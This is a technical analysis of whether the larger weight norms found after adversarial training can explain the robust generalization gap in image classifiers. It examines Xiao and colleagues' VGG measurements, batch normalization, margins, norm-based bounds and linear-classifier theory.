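Modest differences in the norm of each layer are enough to make the product of the norms differ by several orders of magnitude. From a given difference in the product, we can calculate how much larger the norm of each layer has to be on average.

| Difference in the product | 11 layers | 16 layers | 19 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 11% | 7.5% | 6% |
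| 10 times | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| 100 times | 52% | 33% | 27% |
| 1,000 times | 87% | 54% | 44% |

For VGG-16, a product of 10¹² corresponds to a geometric mean layer norm (the 16th root of the product) of 5.6, and a product of 10¹⁵ corresponds to 8.7. The thousandfold range in the plots therefore reflects an increase of about 50% in the mean layer norm.

An average of this kind doesn't show which layers differ. The product would be about the same if all 16 layers were 15% larger or if one layer were ten times as large and the other 15 were unchanged. These cases need different explanations. If only the last layer differs, for instance, the cause may have more to do with how the network scales its scores than with how it recognises images.

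The bound treats both cases alike. If the weight norms of two networks differ by 15% in each layer, the bound for one is ten times as large as for the other. The actual gap is unlikely to be so sensitive.

### The threefold figure for VGG-16

Xiao and colleagues' appendix on weight decay appears to compare the norms of standard and adversarially trained VGG-16 networks directly. The smallest "weight norm" of any adversarially trained network in that experiment was 6.01×10¹², with a weight decay of 4×10⁻³. Standard training gave 1.90×10¹². The adversarially trained network's norm was thus 3.2 times as large, or about 7.5% larger per layer.

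Both values are probably norm-to-margin ratios rather than products of norms. The plot of this experiment is labelled "Frobenius Norm/Margin". Xiao and colleagues also report that the norm fell steadily as they raised the weight decay from 1×10⁻³ to 9×10⁻³, so the norm can't have been smallest at 4×10⁻³. The ratio could have been, because the margin shrinks along with the norms as the weight decay grows. From 6×10⁻³ upwards the margin is negative, which makes the ratio negative too.

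This changes what we can infer about the norms from the threefold difference. Suppose the standard network has a margin of 7. If the adversarially trained network has a margin of 3.5, its product of norms is only 1.6 times as large, or 3% larger per layer. If its margin is below about 2.2, its product is smaller than the standard network's. A margin that low is quite possible, since a weight decay only 1.5 times as strong makes the margin negative.

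The two values show that a weight decay eight times the usual one didn't bring the ratio down to the level of standard training, but this doesn't establish that the weights were still larger. Evidence for larger norms has to come from the plots that show the product separately.

### Networks that compute the same function

Two networks can compute the same function but have different products of weight norms. Whether this undermines the comparison depends on which changes to the weights preserve the function and whether training is likely to make them.

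In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 changes neither the function nor the product of the layers' norms. Rescaling the weights into and out of a single hidden unit in the same way also preserves the function, but it can change the product. In the earlier example with two hidden units, it raised the product from 2 to 10.1, and a larger factor can make the product arbitrarily large.

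There is a limit in the other direction. Take a network with one hidden layer, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the Euclidean lengths of the weights into and out of hidden unit i. Rescaling the unit by a positive factor $c_i$ changes these lengths to $c_ia_i$ and $b_i/c_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two layers' norms satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{c_i^2}}\;\ge\;\sum_i a_ib_i .$$

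The right-hand side doesn't depend on the factors $c_i$. It is the smallest product any rescaling can produce, and in the example it equals 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, the value before rescaling.

Weight decay pushes networks towards this minimum. It penalises the sum of all squared weights, to which unit i contributes $c_i^2a_i^2+b_i^2/c_i^2$. This contribution is smallest when the weights into the unit have the same length as the weights out of it. When this holds for every unit, the product equals $\sum_i a_ib_i$. Weight decay also pushes deeper networks towards the smallest product, because rescaling whole layers can always make their norms equal without changing the product, and when the norms are equal, the sum of squares is smallest when the product is smallest.

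We can also estimate how quickly the two lengths become equal. When gradient descent takes small steps, the loss changes the squared length of the weights into a ReLU unit and that of the weights out of it by equal amounts. Only weight decay therefore changes the difference between them, multiplying it by $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where λ is the weight decay and t is the sum of the learning rates over all updates. With the schedule of Xiao and colleagues, 50,000 images and batches of 128 (a common size), t is about 4,100 and the factor is about 0.016, so less than 2% of the original difference would remain. With only 10,000 images there are a fifth as many updates, and more than 40% would remain. Momentum, which is often added to SGD and carries over part of each update to the next, would shrink the difference faster.

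The objection that hidden units can be rescaled is weak for ordinary ReLU networks trained with weight decay, because both networks in a pair should end up fairly close to the smallest product of weight norms that their functions allow, at least with the full training set. The objection is stronger for runs without weight decay and for networks with batch normalization.

### Batch normalization

Many image networks have a batch-normalization layer after each convolution. It takes the output z of a unit, subtracts the mean μ over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale s and adds a learned shift t:

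$$z\;\mapsto\; s\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+t .$$

If all the weights into the unit become ten times as large, z, μ and σ do too, so the result stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The length of these weights therefore doesn't affect what the network computes. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10 makes the product of norms ten times as large without changing any scores, and no other layer's weights have to shrink to compensate.

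A network of this kind still has a meaningful norm, but one has to compute it from different numbers. After training, μ and σ are fixed averages, so the normalization is just a multiplication and an addition. Batch-norm fusion folds both into the layer before. If w stands for the weights into the unit and b for its bias, the fused unit has

$$w'=\frac{s}{\sigma}\,w,\qquad b'=t+\frac{s}{\sigma}\,(b-\mu).$$

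Suppose a unit has raw weights (3, 4), a standard deviation of 2 and a scale of 1. The raw weights have length 5, and the fused weights (1.5, 2) have length 2.5. If the raw weights grow to (30, 40), their length rises to 50, but the standard deviation rises to 20, so the fused weights are still (1.5, 2).

Fusion divides a unit's weights by its standard deviation, which can change which network has the larger weight norm. For example, suppose a unit has raw weights (3, 4) and a standard deviation of 1 after standard training, and raw weights (6, 8) and a standard deviation of 4 after adversarial training. The raw norm doubles from 5 to 10, while the fused norm falls from 5 to 2.5.

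The theorem requires the fused weights. It applies to networks that alternate weight matrices and activation functions, and a network with batch normalization has that form only after fusion. Even then, the fused layers have biases, which the theorem leaves out. Putting the raw weights into the formula does not give a valid bound. Weight decay acts on the raw weights, so it does not keep the product of the fused matrices' norms near its minimum.

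Xiao and colleagues do not mention batch normalization. VGG networks exist with and without it, so it is unclear whether theirs had it and, if so, which weights went into the product. The initial learning rate of 0.1 is weak evidence that they did, since deep VGG networks are hard to train at such a high rate without normalization.

If the networks had no batch normalization, or if the researchers fused it into the weights, the larger product reflects a difference in what the networks compute. If they measured raw weights in networks with batch normalization, the larger product shows only that adversarial training left longer weight vectors in layers where length doesn't matter, which has no bearing on the bound. The smaller margins would be unaffected, since the margin depends only on the scores.

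### Large norms and sensitivity to attack

Adversarial training gives networks larger norms, which may seem odd for a method meant to make them less sensitive to small changes. The product of the layers' (1,∞) norms limits how far an ℓ∞ attack on the image can move the scores, so one might expect adversarial training to reduce this product.

The bound is far too loose to support that reasoning. In the plots of Xiao and colleagues, the products of (1,∞) norms for VGG-16 are around 10²¹ to 10²². Multiplying 10²¹ by a radius of 8/255 gives a bound of about 3×10¹⁹ on the change in each score, whereas the margins of these networks are in single digits.

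The adversarially trained VGG-19 has larger weight norms than the standard VGG-19 but is less sensitive to the attack. The attack turned every training margin of the standard network negative, while almost all of the adversarially trained network's margins stayed positive.

This is possible because large weights can cancel. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units that each compute ρ(10x), and an output of 10 times the first unit minus 9.9 times the second. For positive x the output is 100x − 99x = x, so a change in the input changes the output by the same amount. A single hidden unit with both weights equal to 1 gives the same output with a product of norms of 1. The two-unit network's product is about 199, and no rescaling of the units can bring it below 199.

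A larger product alone therefore does not indicate whether a network is robust. The bound relates the product to the difference between training and test performance, but the cancellation that makes the product a poor guide to sensitivity may also make it a poor guide to that difference.

### Weight distributions in other architectures

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) covered many more architectures but measured something else. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, they trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10, each with and without PGD adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. These included VGG, several residual networks and a range of vision transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image. They trained every model for 100 epochs with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

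Liu and colleagues then plotted histograms of the weights of adversarially trained networks and computed each network's sparsity ratio, the share of weights whose absolute value is below 1% of the largest weight. Two transformer-type networks, PVTv2 and CoAtNet, had the highest sparsity. They also had the highest accuracy on a test that counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every one of several attacks, including kinds not used in training. On this test PVTv2 reached 33.5% and a ResNet 14.3%.

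The argument linking sparsity to robustness starts with linear classifiers, where limiting the sum of the absolute weights removes the factor √d and favours sparse weights. Liu and colleagues extend this argument to deep networks by analogy. The argument fits bounds that use the sum of absolute entries better than bounds that use the product of Frobenius norms.

The sparsity ratio and the Frobenius norm can rise together. For example, in a layer with 99 weights of 0.02 and one of 1, the threshold is 0.01, no weight is below it, and the norm is 1.02. If the largest weight grows to 3, the threshold rises to 0.03 and the norm to 3.01. The other 99% of the weights now count as small, although they have not changed. Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes the norm ten times as large but does not change the sparsity ratio.

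Liu and colleagues also studied a different outcome from the robust generalization gap, which compares training and test performance under one attack. They compared test accuracies under several attacks. The order of the two networks reverses under the ℓ∞ PGD attack used in training, where test accuracy is 54.2% for the ResNet and 46.5% for PVTv2.

Liu and colleagues' histograms compare adversarially trained architectures only with one another, so they don't show whether adversarial training increases weight norms. Testing that would also require the weights of the standard networks, and any batch normalization would have to be fused before computing the norms. Liu and colleagues trained standard versions of all 20 architectures and have released the weights of the adversarially trained versions.

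## How much of the gap larger norms could account for

The argument that larger norms widen the robust generalization gap rests largely on four measurements. Xiao and colleagues trained one VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 with standard training and another with adversarial training, and measured the errors of both on unperturbed and attacked images.

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap (percentage points) |
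|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unperturbed | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Standard | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unperturbed | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The standard network has a gap of 10.45 points and the adversarially trained network has a gap of 58.90, each measured on the kind of image that network was trained on. Xiao and colleagues want to explain this difference of 48.45 points.

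Write E for the standard gap and Ẽ for the robust gap of a network. The argument treats each gap as proportional to its upper bound, which is the product of two factors:

$$E(f_{\text{std}})\propto C_{\text{std}}W_{\text{std}},\qquad E(f_{\text{adv}})\propto C_{\text{std}}W_{\text{adv}},\qquad \tilde E(f_{\text{adv}})\propto C_{\text{adv}}W_{\text{adv}}.$$

W is the norm-to-margin ratio of the trained network. C collects everything that does not depend on the trained weights:

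$$C_{\text{std}}=\frac{B\sqrt l}{\sqrt n},\qquad C_{\text{adv}}=\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Adversarial training raises W, and C is larger for the robust gap than for the standard gap. The three bounds therefore increase in the same order as the three gaps. Xiao and colleagues say that W accounts for the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points and C for the rise from 26.34 to 58.90 points.

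Taken at face value, this attributes 15.89 of the 48.45 points, or 33%, to W. That share assumes that W changes first, and the order matters because the two factors multiply. W raises the gap by a factor of 2.52 and C by a factor of 2.24. If C changed first, the gap would go from 10.45 to 23.37 points, and W would add the remaining 35.53 points, or 73%. So even if every premise were right, at least a quarter of the difference would be unrelated to the weights. The norms' share would be smaller than W's, because W also includes the margin.

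### Whether gaps are proportional to their bounds

Proportionality is a much stronger claim than an upper bound can support, and it has a consequence that we can check. If all four gaps were proportional to C times W, they would satisfy

$$E(f_{\text{std}})\,\tilde E(f_{\text{adv}})=E(f_{\text{adv}})\,\tilde E(f_{\text{std}}).$$

The robust gap of the standard network would then be 10.45 × 58.90 / 26.34, or about 23 points. The measured value is zero.

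Xiao and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate because the standard network misclassifies every attacked training image. The restriction is reasonable, since the network's margins on attacked images are negative and the bound is uninformative for this network. But the restriction also shows that the gap depends on how well a network fits its training data, which neither C nor W measures.

It also removes the only case that could have contradicted the argument. The three remaining gaps can always be matched exactly by choosing the two factors to fit, here 2.52 for W and 2.24 for C. Testing the argument requires estimating these factors independently of the gaps.

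Xiao and colleagues computed bounds on the robust and standard generalization gaps of VGG-19 in 2023. On CIFAR-10, the bound on the robust gap was 45 times the bound on the standard gap, but the robust gap itself was only 5.6 times the standard gap. If the gap grew as some power of the bound, the exponent would have to be 2.4 on MNIST, 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on CIFAR-100, whereas proportionality requires an exponent of 1 on all three.

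Part of the mismatch is unavoidable because a gap cannot exceed 100 points, so a gap of 10.45 points can grow by a factor of at most 9.6. W has no such limit, and it would rise by a factor of about 2.5 if the norm of each of the 19 layers were 5% larger.

An experiment that shrank the bound also suggests that the robust generalization gap does not shrink in proportion to it. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, capped the spectral norm of every layer while adversarially training AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Their bounds became about 100,000 times tighter, partly because those bounds contain an extra term that also grows with the norms. If the gap had shrunk in proportion, even a gap of 100 points would have fallen to 0.001 points. Accuracy on PGD-attacked test images rose by 11 points, which could have closed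 the gap only if it had been small to begin with. Farnia and colleagues describe the gap without regularization as potentially quite large.

Two networks can also have the same ratio and generalize differently. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) compared pairs of networks with nearly identical distributions of the margin divided by the Frobenius norms, which is the inverse of W computed image by image, and found that their test accuracies differed. One network in each pair came from rejection sampling, which draws candidates at random and keeps the suitable ones, and the other from gradient-based training that aimed to match the first network's margins. These experiments did not involve adversarial training.

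### Two gaps in one network

The gaps of 26.34 and 58.90 points belong to the same network. Its weights are the same whether we test it on attacked or unperturbed images, so the product of norms cannot explain why one gap is 2.24 times the other, and the difference must come from the attack, the margin or the constant.

The effect of the attack is easy to describe. An adversary may leave an image unchanged, so every test image that the network misclassifies without an attack also counts as a robust error. The robust test error is therefore the standard test error plus the share of images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them:

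$$58.92\%=26.34\%+32.58\%.$$

The network classifies 73.66% of the unperturbed test images correctly. An attack can change the outcome for 44% of those, but for only 0.02% of the training images. The rise from 26.34 to 58.90 points thus occurs because the network's decisions are stable within the radius around training images but not around many test images.

A product of norms is one number for the whole network, so it is the same for training and test images. Large norms allow the network's decisions to be stable around some images and unstable around others, and the bound limits how common this difference can be. This doesn't show that the norms cause the difference.

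Norms could still influence the size of both gaps. An adversarially trained network with smaller norms might misclassify fewer unperturbed test images, and an attack might overturn fewer of its correct decisions. We cannot determine whether this is true from two measurements on one network.

### How much the constant can explain

With the formulas that Xiao and colleagues use, the constant for the robust gap is far larger than the constant for the standard gap:

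$$\frac{C_{\text{adv}}}{C_{\text{std}}}=\frac{B+\varepsilon}{B}\;h\sqrt{\log l}.$$

The input counts as a layer when determining the width h, so h is at least 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With 19 layers, √(log l) is about 1.7. The constants therefore differ by a factor of at least 5,400, compared with a factor of 2.24 between the gaps.

Nearly all of the 5,400 comes from width and depth, which are the same for both gaps because the network is the same. These factors appear in only one constant because the two bounds come from different proofs. The standard constant comes from a 2018 bound that Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir proved by removing a network's layers one at a time. The adversarial constant comes from the proof that builds a grid for every weight matrix.

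We can compare like with like by setting ε to zero in the adversarial theorem, which gives a valid bound for unperturbed images with the same width and depth factors. The ratio of the constants is then

$$\frac{B+\varepsilon}{B}=\frac{1+8/255}{1}\approx1.03$$

for colour values between 0 and 1. The 2023 and 2024 bounds, which match their counterparts for ordinary training, lead to much the same result.

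Measuring images by their Euclidean length changes little. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 can add at most ε√d = 1.74 to the length of a CIFAR-10 image. That is about 3% of the length of the longest possible image (55.4) and about 6% of the length of an image with a root-mean-square colour value of 0.5 (27.7). In 2024, Xiao and colleagues likewise described the effect of the dimension as minimal. For the attack term alone to supply a factor of 2.24, the longest training image would need a length of about 1.4. Its colour values would be around 6 out of 255, so every image in the collection would be almost black.

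These calculations undermine the claim that C accounts for the rise from 26.34 to 58.90 points. They also conflict with Xiao and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that extra terms in robust bounds come only from the proof methods. In the 2026 argument, a constant made up mostly of such terms accounts for 32.56 of the 48.45 points.

Although the factor is only 1.03, the same attack raises the standard network's test error from 10.45% to 100%. A perturbation that barely changes the length of an image can change the scores a great deal if it points in a direction the network is sensitive to. The bound accounts for the attack only through the size of the input and the margin, so the constant reflects almost none of this effect.

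### Whether a smaller margin fills the difference

The remaining candidate is the margin. For both gaps of the adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues use the margin on attacked images, although the standard gap calls for the larger margin on unperturbed ones. Write P for the product of norms, and $\gamma_{\text{clean}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{attacked}}$ for the two margins. With matching constants, the ratio of the two bounds becomes

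$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,P/\gamma_{\text{attacked}}}{B\,P/\gamma_{\text{clean}}}=1.03\times\frac{\gamma_{\text{clean}}}{\gamma_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

The product of norms cancels, so the margin on unperturbed images would have to be about 2.2 times the margin on attacked images to reach 2.24.

Xiao and colleagues do not report margins on unperturbed images for the adversarially trained networks. In their plots for VGG-19, the 5th-percentile margins lie between about 4.5 and 8. If the margin on attacked images were 5, the margin on unperturbed images would have to be about 11, well above every margin in the plots, including those of the standard networks on unperturbed images. An adversarially trained network could have a margin that large, since it has to keep some margin after the attack, but the published numbers don't show that it does. Anyone with the trained networks could check by computing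 the 5th-percentile margin on unperturbed training images.

If the margins turned out to differ by a factor of 2.2, the bounds would reproduce the ratio between the two gaps. That would support bounds that use margins, but not the claim that larger norms explain the ratio. It would still be unclear why the gap should be inversely proportional to the margin, since this relation, too, comes from an upper bound.

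### What the order of the gaps supports

Xiao and colleagues could reply that all this asks too much of their argument. They use the bounds as approximations, and their aim is to explain why the robust gap after adversarial training is larger than the standard gap after standard training. For that purpose, the order of the gaps matters more than their exact sizes. In the three cases where the network fits its training data, the order is the one that the bounds predict:

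$$\tilde E(f_{\text{adv}})>E(f_{\text{adv}})>E(f_{\text{std}}).$$

The 2023 results agree on all three datasets.

This reply is fair, but it leaves no way to estimate how much of the gap the norms explain. If only the order counts, a rise in W might account for most of the 48.45 points, a few of them or none. The figures of 33% and 73% assume proportionality, so they would no longer apply.

Half of the predicted order is also guaranteed in advance. When a network makes almost no training errors on either kind of image, its gaps nearly equal its test errors, and the robust test error can never be smaller than the standard test error. Apart from the small difference in training errors, the robust gap must then be at least as large as the standard gap whatever the network's weights are, so finding that 58.90 is larger than 26.34 is not evidence for a theory about norms.

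The remaining comparison is between the standard gaps of 26.34 and 10.45 points. It could have contradicted the explanation but didn't, because the network with the larger W has the larger gap. However, many other quantities would also put the two networks in the right order. Computing time does, for example, since adversarial training with 20 attack steps per update computes about 21 gradients for every one in standard training. The training images also differed, as one network was trained only on attacked images and the other only on unperturbed ones. Xiao and colleagues mention overfitting to adversarial examples as a possible reason for the larger standard gap.

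The comparison also concerns accuracy on unperturbed images, whereas the weight-norm explanation is about the robust gap. Comparing robust gaps in the same way would require two networks that both fit the attacked training images but differ in W. The standard network has a robust training error of 100%, so both networks would have to be adversarially trained.

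## Why adversarial training can raise or lower weight norms

Xiao and colleagues measured larger weight norms after adversarial training. In a linear classifier, adversarial training can raise or lower the norm, depending mainly on whether the classifier can withstand the attack on its own training data. The attack adds what looks like a weight penalty to the loss, which would normally make the weights smaller, but the same formula can also make them larger.

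### The worst-case loss of a linear classifier

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score w·x. Its loss is φ(y w·x), where φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss φ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An adversary may add any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to the input x, which changes y w·x by y w·δ.

The dual norm of w is the largest change in the score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

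$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}w\cdot u.$$

A perturbation of size ε can therefore lower y w·x by ε‖w‖\* and no more. Since φ is decreasing, the lowest score gives the highest loss, and the inner maximization disappears:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\varphi\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The dual norm is the Euclidean length of w for a Euclidean attack and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an ℓ∞ attack. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, a Euclidean attack lowers the score by 0.5 and an ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 0.7.

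Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, rewrote the Euclidean case in a way that separates the attack from the weights. The score equals ‖w‖ times d(x), the signed distance of x from the decision boundary, so the attacked loss is

$$\varphi\big(\|w\|\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)\big).$$

Weight decay acts on ‖w‖, which multiplies the distances from the boundary, while the attack subtracts ε from each distance. If an image lies on the correct side and farther than ε from the boundary, its distance minus ε is positive, so a longer w lowers the loss. If the image lies closer than ε or on the wrong side, a longer w raises the loss.

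Suppose ε = 0.5 and ‖w‖ doubles from 1 to 2. For an image at distance 0.8 on the correct side, the logistic loss falls from 0.55 to 0.44. For an image at distance 0.2, it rises from 0.85 to 1.04. Adversarial training adds up these effects over the whole training set.

### When the attack shrinks the weights

When the attack pushes an image far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, φ(z) is close to −z, so the attacked loss is approximately −y w·x + ε‖w‖\*. The second term is an ordinary norm penalty with coefficient ε.

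Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact version of this. They used the hinge loss, max(1 − z, 0), and gave the adversary a total budget c to divide among the n training examples. If no linear classifier can separate the classes, then for every w

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(1-y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i),0\big)=c\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i,0\big).$$

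The proof relies on every classifier getting at least one example wrong. The adversary can use the whole budget on that example, where each unit of movement adds ‖w‖\* to the loss, and no other use of the budget raises the loss more. When the classes are separable, there may be no such example. Some of the budget then goes into moving examples that have zero loss, and the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

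Adversarial training imposes a larger penalty than this, because the adversary can perturb each image separately by up to ε. If all n images are on the sloping part of the hinge, the penalty totals nε‖w‖\*. As the classifier improves and more images reach the flat part, the penalty weakens.

Galloway and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s under an ℓ∞ attack with radius 0.25, a quarter of the full range of pixel values. They report that the sum of the absolute weights fell steadily while the training loss rose. The finished classifier correctly classified about 96% of unperturbed test images and 71% of attacked ones, which suggests that no linear classifier could withstand this attack on all the training images. With a radius of 0.5, training failed.

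In linear regression the attack can never push the norm above a fixed ceiling, at least when there are more weights than training examples. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, showed that the worst-case squared error on one example is

$$\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Up to a certain radius, adversarial training provably returns the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, and beyond a second, larger radius it returns zero. At any radius ε, the norm of the trained weights cannot exceed that of the smallest exact fit, w₀. The average loss of w₀ is ε²‖w₀‖\*², and any other w has a loss of at least ε²‖w‖\*², so a w with a larger norm than w₀ cannot be the minimum.

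Ribeiro and colleagues found that, on a diabetes dataset with 10 variables and 442 patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training produced almost the same weights as the Lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

### When the attack enlarges the weights

A single training example shows how classification differs from regression. Let the input and target both be 1, with a single weight w. In regression, the worst-case loss is (|1 − w| + ε|w|)², where ε is the attack radius. This loss is smallest at w = 1 when ε < 1 and at w = 0 when ε > 1, so a stronger attack never increases the weight.

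The same example can be turned into a classification problem by requiring a score of at least 1 under attack. The attacked score is w(1 − ε) for positive w, so the smallest weight that meets the requirement is 1/(1 − ε), which grows with the radius ε. A larger weight would overshoot the target in regression, but a classification score only has to reach a minimum, so the classifier can compensate for the attack by making all its scores larger.

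The argument extends to any linearly separable training set. Let g be the best achievable Euclidean margin, meaning the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from all training points while classifying them correctly. Under a Euclidean attack, we want the smallest w with

$$y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|\ge1\quad\text{for all } i.$$

Write w as its length times a unit vector u. The condition becomes

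$$\|w\|\Big(\min_i\,y_i\,u\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\Big)\ge1.$$

No direction u makes the minimum larger than g, so

$$\|w\|\ge\frac{1}{g-\varepsilon},$$

and the direction with margin g attains this value. With g = 1, the smallest norm is 1 without an attack, 2 at ε = 0.5 and 10 at ε = 0.9.

The direction of w is the same in all three cases, so the three classifiers make identical decisions on every input. They have the same robust training error, robust test error, and gap between the two at any evaluation radius, so a tenfold larger norm has no effect on generalization here.

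The norm-to-margin ratio also appears to rise from 1 to 10 if we follow the usual practice and compute the margin on unperturbed images after standard training and on attacked images after adversarial training. If we attack both classifiers at ε = 0.9, the one with norm 1 has a margin of 0.1 and the one with norm 10 has a margin of 1. Both ratios are then 10, so the apparent rise in this example comes entirely from how we measured the margin.

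Under an ℓ∞ attack, increasing the radius can change the best direction but cannot lower the norm. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes the solution as the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin on the training set after each point is expanded into a box of possible attacked inputs. The smallest norm is 1 divided by that margin. Larger boxes reduce the margin, so the norm rises, and it grows without bound as the boxes approach the size at which no linear boundary fits between the classes.

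### Which effect wins

Li and colleagues also proved the attack radius at which one effect replaces the other. For the exponential loss φ(z) = e⁻ᶻ, this threshold is the best margin, measured in the norm of the attack. If the radius is smaller, the worst-case loss has no finite minimum point, because a classifier that withstands the attack can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights. If the radius is larger, there is exactly one finite solution, which is also the solution of ordinary training with an explicit norm penalty.

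This is a sharp boundary, but most real training runs include weight decay, which keeps the weights finite on both sides of it. To see what happens then, take the single example from before, with input 1 and label +1, and minimise

$$e^{-(1-\varepsilon)w}+\frac\lambda2w^2$$

with λ = 0.0005.

| Radius ε | Optimal weight w | Attacked score (1 − ε)w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
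| 0.9 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 0.963 | 27 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight rises almost fivefold and then collapses. At the optimum, the loss pulls the weight up with strength (1 − ε)e^(−(1−ε)w), and weight decay pulls it down with equal strength, λw. A larger radius strengthens the upward pull when the attacked score is above 1 and weakens it when the score is below 1. For the logistic loss, this threshold is about 1.28 instead of 1. If λ is above 1/e (about 0.37), the attacked score is below 1 even at radius zero, so any attack shrinks the weight.

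The attack tends to enlarge the weights when the classifier fits the attacked data with wide margins and weight decay is weak. It tends to shrink them when it is too strong for the classifier to fit the attacked data, or when weight decay is strong. The VGG networks that Xiao and colleagues trained with normal weight decay fitted almost all the attacked training images, with 5th-percentile margins of roughly 4 or more. If a deep network behaved like a linear classifier, the attack would raise the weight norms of these networks, which agrees with the larger norms Xiao and colleagues measured.

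### What carries over to deep networks

The penalty in the linear formula acts on w because w is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, that is, the rate at which the score changes as the input moves. In a deep network, the gradient and the weights are different things. Galloway and colleagues approximate the effect of a small Euclidean attack on p(x), the probability that the network assigns to the correct class:

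$$p(x+\delta)\approx p(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\,p(x)\|_2.$$

The attack therefore penalises steep gradients near the training images, not large weights. A network can reduce its gradients by shrinking its weights, but it can also keep large weights whose effects cancel, as the two-unit network above did when it computed x as 100x − 99x. So we can't conclude from the penalty that adversarial training shrinks the weights of deep networks.

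The argument for larger weights carries over more directly. Take two training points with opposite labels at distance r, and let f be a network with a single score. Suppose that f is at least m everywhere within ε of the first point and at most −m everywhere within ε of the second. Draw a straight line between the points. It leaves the first ball after a distance ε and enters the second ball when ε remains, so the score must fall by at least 2m over a distance of r − 2ε. The Lipschitz constant L of the network, which is the largest change in the score per unit of distance, therefore satisfies

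$$L\ge\frac{2m}{r-2\varepsilon}.$$

In a ReLU network, each layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, and the activations don't stretch them at all. For a Euclidean attack, this gives

$$\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_F\;\ge\;\prod_{j=1}^l\|W_j\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{2m}{r-2\varepsilon}.$$

Dividing by m turns this into a lower bound on the norm-to-margin ratio, so scaling up the network can't avoid it. The bound also agrees with the linear result. If the two points are the whole training set, the best margin g is r/2, and with m = 1 the bound is 1/(g − ε).

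For an ℓ∞ attack, we measure the distance r in the ℓ∞ norm and replace the spectral norms with the (1,∞) norms. The attack raises the bound from 2m/r to 2m/(r − 2ε), a factor of r/(r − 2ε). At the usual radius of ε = 8/255, 2ε is about 0.063, and the factor depends on how close the nearest two differently labelled images are.

| ℓ∞ distance between the nearest pair (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Increase in the lower bound |
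|---|---|
| 0.07 | 9.7 times |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.1 times |

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, assume that the classes are more than 2ε apart and cite measurements on real image datasets by Yang and colleagues (2020) as support. This separation guarantees only that a robust classifier exists. For the bound to rise tenfold, the nearest pair of points from different classes would have to be less than 0.07 apart, barely more than 2ε.

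The nearest pair matters less in practice, however, because real networks far exceed the bound. If the nearest pair is 0.2 apart and the attacked margin is 5, the product of (1,∞) norms must be at least 10/(0.2 − 0.063), or about 73. With several classes, the requirement is half as large, because a margin is the difference between two scores. The measured products for VGG-16 are around 10²¹ to 10²². If all 16 layers had equal norms, the bound would require a norm of about 1.3 per layer, while the measured products correspond to about 20 or more.

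A network with a product of 10²¹ could meet the requirement with or without the attack, so the need to separate the closest pair of images cannot force the norms up. If fitting attacked images does require larger weights, it must be because the network has to fit many images at once with a limited number of units.

### Whether small-norm networks can fit attacked images

Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small weight norms cannot fit the adversarial examples in the training set, so training has to reach solutions with larger norms, which generalize poorly. They add that the hypothesis fits their observations, but that fully validating it would take large-scale experiments beyond the scope of their work.

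The hypothesis must specify a margin to be testable. Scaling down all the weights of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change its decisions, so zero robust training error alone puts no lower limit on the norm. The claim has to be that small-norm networks cannot fit the attacked images with a given margin, or equivalently that the smallest possible norm-to-margin ratio is larger under attack.

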